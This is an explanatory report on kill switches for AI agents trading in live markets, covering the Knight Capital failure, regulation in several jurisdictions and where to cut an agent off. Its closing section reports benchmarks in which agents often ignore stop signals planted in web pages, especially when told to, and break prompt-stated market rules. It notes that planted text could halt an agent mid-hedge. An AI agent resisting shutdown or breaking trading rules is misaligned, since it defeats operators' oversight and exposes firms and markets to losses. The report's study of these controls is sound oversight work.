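# Kill switches for AI agents that trade in live markets: who can trigger them, what operators see, how fast they act and how open positions are cleaned up

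## What a kill switch does when software is trading

In electronic trading, a kill switch is a control that immediately stops an automated trader and keeps it stopped until an authorised person restarts it. Trading firms and exchanges developed kill switches for conventional algorithms, which follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Some trading software today is an AI agent, which uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools. An AI agent can place orders faster than a person can read them, and switching it off does not undo the orders it has already sent or the trades it has already made.

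### The path of a trade

An agent's order goes first to the order gateway, the system that all of a firm's orders pass through on the way to market. The gateway forwards it to a broker, a firm with the right to trade on exchanges for others (large trading firms are often their own brokers). The broker sends it to a venue, an exchange or other market that matches buyers with sellers. The sender can still try to cancel the order until it is matched, after which the trade binds both sides in all but exceptional cases. A clearing house then clears the trade by standing between the two sides, working out what each owes and making sure that money and shares change hands.

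A working order is an order that has reached a venue but has not yet been fully executed or cancelled. A position is what a firm owns or owes as a result of executed trades, and it gains or loses value as prices move. A hedge is a position a firm holds to offset the risk of another position.

Suppose an agent forecasts that one carmaker will do better than the rest of its industry. The carmaker's shares cost $50, and a fund that holds the whole industry costs $100 a unit. The agent sends an order to buy 1,000 of the shares. After every 200 it buys, it sells 100 units of the fund short, which means it sells borrowed units and buys them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. If all car shares drop together, the gain on the fund roughly cancels the loss on the carmaker. Someone stops the agent when it has bought 600 shares ($30,000) and sold 200 units of the fund ($20,000), just before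 it sells the next 100. The firm's hedge is now $10,000 too small, and its order for the other 400 shares is still live.

### Four things that "kill" may mean

People use "kill switch" for at least four acts, each with a different result: ending the agent's process on the computer where it runs, blocking its new orders, cancelling its working orders, and closing its positions.

| Act, taken alone | Working order afterwards | Positions afterwards | What can still happen |
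|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | 400 shares | 600 shares, 200 fund units short | The order fills and nobody extends the hedge |
| Block new orders | 400 shares | 600 shares, 200 fund units short | The order fills and the block rejects the hedge |
| Cancel working orders | None | 600 shares, or more if a fill comes first; 200 fund units short | The agent, still running, sends the order again |
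| Close positions | 400 shares | None | The order fills and opens a new position |

Ending the process is the closest thing to pulling a plug, and in this example it does harm. The venue still holds the order for 400 shares and can match it after the agent has stopped. If the order fills, the firm owns $50,000 of the carmaker against $20,000 of hedge, and the gap has grown from $10,000 to $30,000.

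Blocking new orders works better as a first step, as long as the block lets cancellations through. A gateway that rejects every message from the agent's account also rejects requests to cancel its orders. Cancelling, which is what European rules on algorithmic trading mean by a kill function, is only a request, and the venue may match the order before the request arrives.

Closing all positions so that no market exposure remains (traders call this "flattening") is different because it requires new orders. The firm pays the gap between buying and selling prices on those orders, and in a thin market they push the price against it. The orders must also close both halves of the trade. If someone sells the 600 shares but overlooks the fund, the hedge becomes a $20,000 bet that car shares will fall.

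To stop trading and keep it stopped, a kill switch has to block new orders and cancel working ones. Ending the software process is not necessary for this, nor is it sufficient. Whether to close open positions is a judgement about market risk, and it may be better to hold them for a while.

Two other safeguards overlap with the kill switch. A pre-trade control automatically rejects an order before it reaches the market if the order fails a check, such as a size limit. It checks each order but leaves the agent running, so a faulty agent can still send ten thousand orders that each pass. A circuit breaker is a halt or limit that a venue or authority applies to all trading in a market or instrument. It does not affect the faulty agent's orders elsewhere, and it ends whether or not the agent has been fixed, after which the agent can resume trading.

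A circuit breaker may also fail to trigger. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market in which hundreds of AI agents traded the same stock and read the same fake headline. With 400 agents, the price crashed in every run, the kind of event the Bank of England has publicly warned about. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts on the agents themselves, outside the AI model, prevented the crash. Although this was a simulation, it gives firms a reason not to rely on the exchange to stop their agents.

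### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of trading software that nobody could stop in time is that of Knight Capital, and it involved no AI. Knight was a US broker whose trades, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

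The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to venues until the parent was filled. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg without it.

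In July 2012 Knight prepared its order router, SMARS, for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing copy.

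When the retail orders came in, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions (nearly 1,500 a second) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

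From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of that type. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to find the fault afterwards.

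At the open, senior staff saw that something was wrong because a large position was building up in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that applied. It also lagged when volume was high, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

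Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left the problem largely to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the market.

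Several of the SEC's criticisms concern prevention, such as the lack of a double-check that would have found the server that the installation missed. There were also four separate failures in stopping the trading, and fixing any one of them would have left the other three.

The SEC found that Knight lacked procedures to halt SMARS, its order router, when the router's activity became abnormal, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but no such stop covered the router. The team's only remedy was to repair the code, which required them to understand the fault, and they misunderstood it. Disconnecting the router from the trading venues would have worked whichever version of the code was running.

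A separate problem was that senior staff did not know which system to switch off, although they knew within moments of the open that positions were growing. Even with a switch for every system, they would have had to guess which one to use or stop all of them, at a firm that handled a tenth of the market.

Speed matters because faulty software can build up a large position very quickly. The two sides of Knight's final position add up to $6.65 billion, an average of almost $150 million a minute over 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could reject an order. At the average pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. The actual pace was uneven because seven more servers became involved partway through, but even a far slower start would have crossed the limit before a person could have read a screen and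 picked up a telephone. The useful measure is therefore the stop time, the interval from the start of a fault to the moment when no further unwanted trade can occur.

Even a perfect switch, pressed in the forty-fifth minute, would have left Knight with all of those positions to clean up. The main danger was in the 154 individual stocks, whose prices Knight itself had moved. It cannot have been the overall direction of the market, because the long and short sides differed by only $350 million, less than the eventual loss. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. A firm that has driven a price up by buying has to expect it to fall when the buying stops, and to fall further when the firm sells. The SEC's order gives the loss, about 7 per cent of the combined positions, but does not describe how Knight sold them. It records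 that the firm had serious difficulty with its capital requirements and had not arranged to borrow the shares it sold short by mistake.

Knight had also had an earlier incident, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC judged this response too narrow because the changes were meant to keep the exact problem from recurring. The general argument for a kill switch is that it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the fault.

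### What an AI agent adds

SMARS did one job, and anyone who knew the parent order knew what the child orders were for. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes three generations of financial automation: fixed rules, then machine-learning predictions, then agents that carry out a workflow of many steps. The generations differ mainly in how much of the decision process the software covers. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, connected in a loop so that the results of past trades feed into the next decision. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude.

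Several features of this design make stopping harder. One is that an agent with an open-ended instruction, such as "look for opportunities overnight", may at any moment have an open strategy, meaning a plan it has begun but not finished, with its orders, positions and remaining steps. In the carmaker example, the knowledge that the fund sale was a hedge may exist only in the agent's working memory, so ending the process could leave the operators with two unexplained positions. The agent's own explanations help only if they are accurate, and Xia and colleagues point out that this requires structured logs of its decisions. Lasting memory creates the opposite problem, since a restarted agent can read its old plan and resume it.

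An agent may also have several ways to act, such as a broker's trading tool, a web browser and the ability to write and run programs, whereas a conventional algorithm usually has a single connection to the market. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that two run model-written code directly on the host computer, with no sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach). Such a program can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

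Many designs divide the work among sub-agents, typically analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader. If an operator stops only the trader, the manager may keep issuing instructions, and another component may carry them out.

The model often runs on the computers of an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The trading firm cannot switch those off. It can cancel its access, but an agent that loses its model halfway through a plan leaves its working orders at the venue, just as it would if someone had ended its process. Any stop that works by asking the agent to stop is also slower, because the model has to answer first. Of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, none describes a halt that works without waiting for the model, and none of the seven code releases enforces a loss or position limit outside it. These are research prototypes, and the released code has no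 component that sends orders to a market, so the finding does not show what brokers run in practice. It still matters because builders of real systems copy a few of these designs, as Wang and Saxena note.

### How far agents trade real money in 2026

Most of the public figures come from Robinhood, a US retail broker. In May 2026 it announced that customers could have AI agents trade shares from a separate account, which limits the agent to the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). At first customers had to connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use other companies' data and services. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total.

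The number had passed 150,000 by late September, when the company began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a feature called Loops, which lets an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time. They approve each order by default but can turn approvals off, and they bear the losses either way, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). In April, Gong considered "bounded autonomy", in which supervised agents assist with human decisions, the most plausible near-term outcome. A Loop that trades overnight with approvals off is still limited in how much money it can trade, but nobody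 supervises it while the customer sleeps.

The sums that agents manage are small so far. On Robinhood's October earnings call (Chinese version in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026), the company said agents' accounts held more than $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is about 0.06 per cent, or less than $2,000 per account on the September count. Activity is harder to judge. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but does not define the word. That would be about 200 times a day for each of 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes data requests as well as trades.

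Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other firms that let customers connect their own agents. In August, Scalable Capital became the first European bank to open its investment platform to outside assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). Published research is a poor guide to these live services. The 80 trading systems at the core of Xia and colleagues' survey include some tested only on historical prices or in simulation, and the studies report how orders are supposed to execute for only 47 of the 80.

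Professional trading desks appear to be further behind. *AI could shrink trader roles*, an undated Risk.net article, reports that senior figures at banks and asset managers are starting to ask whether agents could replace some traders, with hedging and bond markets among the likely places to begin. But in late November, traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that the value of human relationships and the risk of an agent going rogue would keep them in work for a while.

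## What the rules require of a kill switch

Regulators wrote the existing kill switch rules with conventional algorithms in mind. The rules also cover AI agents, because whether they apply depends on what the software does with an order, not how it reaches a decision. Most bind trading firms, brokers and exchanges. The European and British rules are the most specific about the switch itself.

### Cancelling orders in the EU and the UK

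MiFID II is the EU's main law on financial markets, and a regulation under it, RTS 6, sets requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it connects to in an emergency. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. The UK kept its own copy of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys counts Article 12 among the key provisions for UK firms.

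The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm to combine switches and written procedures to suit its systems, rather than requiring a single button that cancels everything (*Kill functionality*, 2017). But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once. If an agent trades through two brokers' tools and a web browser, the firm may have three switches, but it should not need three approvals to operate them. Where a firm does have one button at the top of a unified system, ESMA suggests gradual procedures around it to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

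In the carmaker example, a firm meets Article 12 when it cancels the order for the last 400 shares, even if the agent is still running and sends the order again a second later. A block on new orders has to come from other parts of RTS 6, such as Article 16, which requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an alert from this monitoring may lead a firm to stop using an algorithm in one instrument, to stop using it altogether or to withdraw from the market. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not answer to the trader must do the monitoring. Knight left its crisis largely to its technology team, but ESMA does not accept an IT department as the risk function because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

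Knight's senior staff also could not tell which system to switch off, and the duty to identify the source of each order bears on that problem. An AI agent's order records have to distinguish it from anything else that trades on the same account, and ideally distinguish its strategies from one another. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective, and expects firms to be able to test each strategy and tell it apart from the rest. An agent told to look for opportunities overnight may devise a different approach every night. The briefing does not explain when a new approach counts as a new strategy that needs its own test.

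A companion regulation, RTS 7, puts duties on venues. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, publishes the British text of its Article 18 as *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*. A venue must be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the member's clearing firm or the regulator. The clearing house can ask too if its rules provide for it. The venue must also have a kill function of its own, for use in three situations:

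- The member, or a client who sends orders directly under a member's name, asks for it and is technically unable to delete the orders.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicates.
- The venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

The first of these matters most to a firm whose own systems have failed, because it lets the firm cancel orders without them. Article 18 also requires venues to be able to cancel completed trades, but only when the venue's own systems malfunction. If a member's agent has gone wrong, whether any of its trades can be undone depends on the venue's general policy on erroneous trades.

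Regulators have been revising both the EU and UK versions of RTS 7. In July 2024, ESMA consulted on recasting the EU text with a focus on circuit breakers (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations*, 2025). The FCA has proposed moving provisions of the UK text into its own handbook (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*).

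The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, gives the fullest description of a kill switch. In supervisory statement SS5/18, the PRA (2018) expects firms to have manual and automated controls that stop trading or prevent user access, and to require manual intervention before trading restarts. No other text here includes manual restart in its description of a kill switch. Each firm must name an owner for its kill switches and decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders when someone uses one. It must also check periodically that the switches work and how fast they act. The written procedure must describe how trading stops and restarts, what to consider in each decision, who can authorise a restart and how the firm tests the switch.

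The PRA also wants a single inventory of risk controls that records where each control is located, who receives its alerts, which other controls it depends on, and whether it changes trading or only notifies someone. If Knight had kept such an inventory, it would have listed the $2 million limit on its 33 Account as unable to reject orders.

SS5/18 sets out expectations rather than rules and applies only to firms that the PRA supervises. It covers all algorithmic trading at those firms, including trading in unregulated instruments such as currencies for immediate delivery.

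### An agent that runs on another company's model

ESMA published its briefing on 26 February 2026, after a review of firms' pre-trade controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, so a firm that departs from it should expect questions.

It interprets the legal definition of algorithmic trading broadly. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The main exceptions are software that only chooses the venue and software that processes completed trades. An investment firm cannot avoid the kill-switch requirement by having a person approve each of the agent's orders, because the software has still set the price or the quantity.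 An agent that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the trade itself is not algorithmic.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA's list of changes that should prompt them to consider retesting includes changes to kill-switch logic, limits or alert triggers, a new outside provider or data feed, retrained or modified machine-learning components, and use of the algorithm in new instruments or venues. If a firm rents its model and the provider replaces the version behind the agent, the agent may behave differently although nobody at the firm has touched its code. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm can reduce both problems by keeping the same model version where the provider allows it, and by treating each move to a new version as a change that needs testing.

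The passage on outsourcing affects the switch's design most directly. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and its contracts should give it an unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention". Asking the model to stop would not meet this standard, because it depends on the provider's computers to produce an answer. Nor would a support request to the provider, which depends on its staff. The firm needs a stop in something it controls, such as its order gateway or its account with a broker.

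ESMA holds a firm as responsible for tools it buys as for trading it outsources. A firm that rents a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore gain little by arguing that it has only bought a component, though the briefing does not discuss such models. ESMA allows a firm to rely on contractual promises for technical requirements that it cannot otherwise meet. But a company that sells the same model to millions of customers may be unwilling to promise compliance with EU trading rules, which is another reason to put the kill switch where it does not depend on such a promise.

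The briefing protects the firm's power to stop the agent, but does not protect the firm if a provider suspends the service or has an outage.

### The "stop" provision in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

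This does not currently apply to trading agents, because the Act attaches its strictest duties to a list of high-risk uses. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the list, though the list is reviewed every year. The financial uses on it are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. A trading agent that talks to customers may fall under the Act's lighter transparency duties, which require telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system but do not require a means of stopping it.

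Article 14 does not apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If the EU did add trading to the list, "safe state" would be hard to define, because a trading agent may halt halfway through building a hedge, whereas a machine tool is usually safe when it stands still. The agent's provider would have to decide what counts as a safe state for a half-finished strategy, a question that Article 12 of RTS 6 does not address.

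### Broker control in the United States

US securities rules place the duty on brokers and let them choose the form of the switch. The main rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight. It requires a broker with market access to have controls that reject orders that appear erroneous, restrict its trading systems to authorised persons, and ensure that surveillance staff immediately receive a report of each execution (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

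The rule requires a broker's controls and procedures to be reasonable. It does not mention a kill switch, but the duty to have one follows from that requirement. Under the same requirement, the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its router. This standard gives brokers freedom in how they build a switch, but it also means they may not learn that their arrangements were inadequate until after an accident.

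Exclusive control has a consequence similar to ESMA's passage on outsourcing. A loss limit in the agent's own instructions, or a spending cap that the customer can change in an app, cannot serve as the broker's control. The broker may use another company's risk software if it keeps exclusive control of it and examines it properly, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. In practice some brokers have fallen short. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their financial limits for them. (FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.)

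FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) comes closer to describing a switch. It suggests that firms provide ways to "quickly disable the algorithm or supporting platform with a minimal number of steps". It also suggests alerts and reconciliation checks that quickly show when an algorithm is producing unintended results, and limits on a trader's ability to evade the controls. A firm that adopts all of these suggested practices may still fall short of its other obligations.

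FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) defines AI agents as systems that complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning may be hard to trace. It invites firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. The passage on agents does not discuss how to stop one or what to do with its orders. For AI tools in general, FINRA suggests logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Those records would help a firm work out afterwards what a stopped agent had been trying to do.

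Another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures trading. In December 2020 it adopted three principles that bind exchanges, published as *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The release mentions kill switches as one of several tools that exchanges and traders had already developed, partly through recommendations from the FIA, the futures industry's trade body. Under this system, a trading firm needs a kill switch only if its exchange or broker requires one.

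The CFTC chose broad principles deliberately. Most commenters, including the exchange operators CME and ICE, preferred them because detailed rules might not suit every market or keep up with technology. Better Markets, an advocacy group, replied that the principles were too imprecise to enforce, and other critics thought that exchanges' incentives differ from a public regulator's. The CFTC answered that it had brought enforcement cases under similar principles. A detailed rule from 2020 might well have described a switch that cuts off a single algorithm at its one connection to the market, which would not be enough for an agent that can also use a browser. But the critics are right that principles give the builder of an agent no minimum standard to test against.

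### India's switch for each retail algorithm

*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail customers. Every order from the algorithm must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The exchange can then use a kill switch on orders with that identifier without cutting off the broker's other customers. SEBI describes the switch as the last level of defence and expects it to halt trading automatically when pre-defined conditions occur.

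The broker is legally the principal and the company that supplies the algorithm is its agent, so the customer has one firm to complain to. Suppliers' strategies must run on the broker's own servers, and the orders must originate there, according to the National Stock Exchange's questions and answers (NSE, 2025). Customers who write their own algorithms host them on their own systems, from a fixed internet address. They must register with the exchange if they send more than 10 orders a second (Tiwari, 2025, *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*). After two postponements, the framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. Brokers with the required systems started on 1 October 2025, and those that needed longer had to take part in a mock trading session by early January, under the circular that set the April date (SEBI, 2025).

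An agent built on a large language model does not fit these rules well. It would probably count as a "black box", SEBI's term for an algorithm whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. SEBI does not specify whether a new model version counts as a change of logic. If it does, an agent could need several registrations a year, and one that revises its own strategy might need them constantly. The hosting rule is also a problem, because the broker can run the agent's program on its own server but usually cannot run the model there.

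A switch that works by identifier also misses any order without one. An agent using a broker's website through a browser looks much like a customer clicking. Brokers must be able to detect orders above the order-rate threshold, but an agent that places a few large orders a day would stay far below it.

### Much on orders, little on positions

The table compares the instruments on who or what can trigger a stop, what operators can see, how fast the stop must work and what happens to the orders and positions left behind.

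| Instrument | Trigger | Visibility | Speed | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 12 (EU and UK firms) | One decision by the firm | Source of each order | "Immediately", with no figure | Cancels orders |
| RTS 7, Article 18 (EU and UK venues) | Venue, member, clearing firm, clearing house or regulator | Venue publishes its policies | No figure | Cancels orders in three situations |
| PRA statement SS5/18 (guidance) | Manual and automated, with manual restart | Inventory of controls and alerts | Firm must assess it | Plan for orders; separate plans for excess exposure |
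| ESMA briefing (guidance) | Firm, without the provider's consent | Trader and independent risk function both monitor | No figure | Cancels orders |
| Rule 15c3-5 (US brokers) | Left to the broker | Immediate execution reports | No figure for a stop | Nothing specific |
| FINRA notice 15-09 (guidance) | Minimal number of steps | Alerts and reconciliation | "Quickly" | Nothing specific |
| CFTC principles (US futures exchanges) | Left to the exchange | Exchange reports significant disruptions | No figure for a stop | Nothing specific |
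| SEBI circular (India) | Automatic, by algorithm | Identifier on each order | No figure | Nothing on positions |
| AI Act, Article 14 (not trading at present) | Person overseeing the system | Overseer can monitor the system | No figure | Halt in a "safe state" |

The rules on stopping trading deal almost entirely with orders. None requires a firm to close or hedge a position after a stop, or even to decide beforehand whether to do so. Several do limit positions before anything goes wrong. For instance, the PRA expects a control on position size, and FINRA criticises brokers whose capital and credit limits are unreasonable.

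The main exception is in a part of SS5/18 that does not mention kill switches. The PRA expects a firm's risk managers to consider what would happen if a malfunction caused trading to stop, or to continue out of control. They must identify the resulting risks, such as exposures above the firm's limits or a failure to meet its obligations, and must "formulate and execute mitigation plans" for each. Together with the kill-switch paragraphs, this amounts to a duty to plan for the positions still open after a stop, at least for firms that the PRA supervises.

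The difference probably reflects each regulator's purpose. ESMA says its rules aim to manage the risk that badly chosen orders endanger market integrity or orderly trading. A position left open after the orders stop mainly endangers the firm that holds it and the firm's creditors, and that risk is the concern of a bank supervisor like the PRA. There is also a good reason not to require firms to close all positions immediately, since such a rule would have forced Knight to trade in stocks whose prices it had just distorted. But the rules leave a gap, because a firm can comply fully with Article 12 without any plan for its positions.

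### Retail users and crypto

Someone who runs an agent on a personal brokerage account has almost no duties under these rules and no right to a kill switch. RTS 6 applies to investment firms and members of trading venues, and FINRA's rules apply to brokers. Customers have only the kill switches that their broker or the agent's supplier chooses to build.

The broker's own duties give customers some protection. Article 12 extends to client orders where applicable, so an EU broker should be able to cancel orders sent by a customer's agent. ESMA goes further and treats a firm as engaged in algorithmic trading if it executes orders initiated by another market participant's algorithm. Its example is one firm generating orders for another to execute. It is not clear from the briefing whether the same reasoning covers a bank such as Scalable Capital when a customer's chatbot sends it an order. If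 it does, a bank that connects to outside assistants must comply with all of RTS 6. In the US, the market access duty falls on the broker connected to the exchange, which may not be the broker whose app the customer uses.

Much crypto trading falls outside these rules. Rule 15c3-5 covers access to securities trading, so it does not apply to coins that are not securities. RTS 6 applies to financial instruments as MiFID II defines them, which include bitcoin futures but not bitcoin itself. The CFTC's principles bind the futures exchanges it regulates, not offshore platforms. SS5/18 may again be the exception, because it extends to a firm's algorithmic trading in unregulated instruments. On that wording, a British bank whose agent traded bitcoin would need a kill switch for it, although the PRA gives currency trading as its example and does not mention crypto. If an individual's agent makes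 the same trades from a private wallet, there is no broker to carry any of these duties.

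## Where to cut an agent off from the market

An agent's decision passes through several systems before it becomes a trade, and a firm can cut the path at any of them. The table starts inside the agent and works outwards. Each row assumes that the firm makes only that cut.

| Where | What it blocks | What keeps running | Who controls it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | New decisions, if the model complies | Everything, until it complies | Anyone who can write to the agent | The model does not read it or does not follow it |
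| Access to the model | New decisions from that model | The agent's program, working orders | The firm or the model's provider | The agent reaches a model by another route |
| The agent's process | The agent's main program | Sub-agents elsewhere, programs it started, working orders | Whoever runs the computer | Other software restarts it |
| Tools and credentials | Actions that need the revoked tool or login | The agent, its other tools, working orders | The firm, or the broker that issued the login | Another login or an open browser session still works |
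| Order gateway | New orders that pass through it | The agent, working orders | The firm | The agent has a way around it, or the gateway is itself faulty |
| Broker | New orders on the account | The agent, its trading through other brokers | The broker, sometimes at the customer's command | It also stops healthy strategies on the account |
| Venue | New orders from the member at that venue | The agent, its trading at other venues | The venue | It may also stop a broker's other customers |

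None of these cuts changes the positions the agent already holds. Cuts further from the agent depend less on its behaviour but are more likely to block legitimate trades.

### Telling the model to stop

The gentlest way to stop an agent is to send the model a message telling it to stop, but this works only if the model complies. A model that complies can cancel its own orders and explain what it was doing, which no outside cut can achieve.

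*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) measured how often AI agents stop when a web page tells them to. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or writing misinformation, on websites built for the test. The researchers put a text stop signal in the second page that each agent opens and record whether the agent halts there before doing any harm. They call the signal an external kill switch, but the model still determines whether the agent stops.

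The test covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok-4.3, the open models Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and a version of Qwen without its safety training. It used 550 harmful prompts and four kinds of signal. The halt rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task before reaching the signal.

| Stop signal | Average share of runs halted at the signal | Harmless tasks GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|
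| None | – | 79% |
| Text found by automated search | 47% | 22% |
| Hidden command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| Character string optimised on another model | 4% | 48% |

Halt rates varied widely around these averages. The best combination, Grok-4.3 in an agent that could also read images, halted in 98 per cent of runs. Averaged over all four signals, GPT-5.2 halted in 46 per cent of runs and Gemma4 in 9 per cent. When the agent's instructions included an order to ignore stop signals, the rate fell to 16 per cent for the searched text and 8 per cent for the hidden command. On average, even the best signal failed to halt the agent at once in more than half of runs, which is consistent with wider evidence that models sometimes resist being shut down.

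Unlike the website owners in this test, a trading firm can put a stop in the agent's own instructions, and its agent is normally doing a legitimate job. The models tested are also no longer the newest. So the figures probably understate how often an agent that is working properly would obey its operator. But firms most need a stop when an agent is not working properly, for instance because it has read manipulated text. The agents in KILLBENCH also always received the signal, whereas a trading agent may be waiting for a tool to finish and read nothing for some time.

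The last column of the table matters for a different reason. A firm stopping its own agent does not mind if the signal also halts harmless work. But if text on a web page can halt an agent, anyone able to plant that text can halt it, perhaps when a hedge is only partly in place.

### Why the block belongs outside the model

A model may not follow trading rules written into its prompt, just as it may not follow a stop message. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated account of $100,000 and told them the rules of the market, such as a limit on daily price moves. A rule checker outside the model accepted or rejected each order. On average, it rejected 8.9 per cent of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 per cent from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9 per cent from the Chinese model Kimi K3.

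Some of the prompts pressed the models to maximise profit or avoid detection, and the standard prompt left out a few figures that the checker used. In runs that included those figures, the rates were still 7.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3 per cent for Claude Fable.

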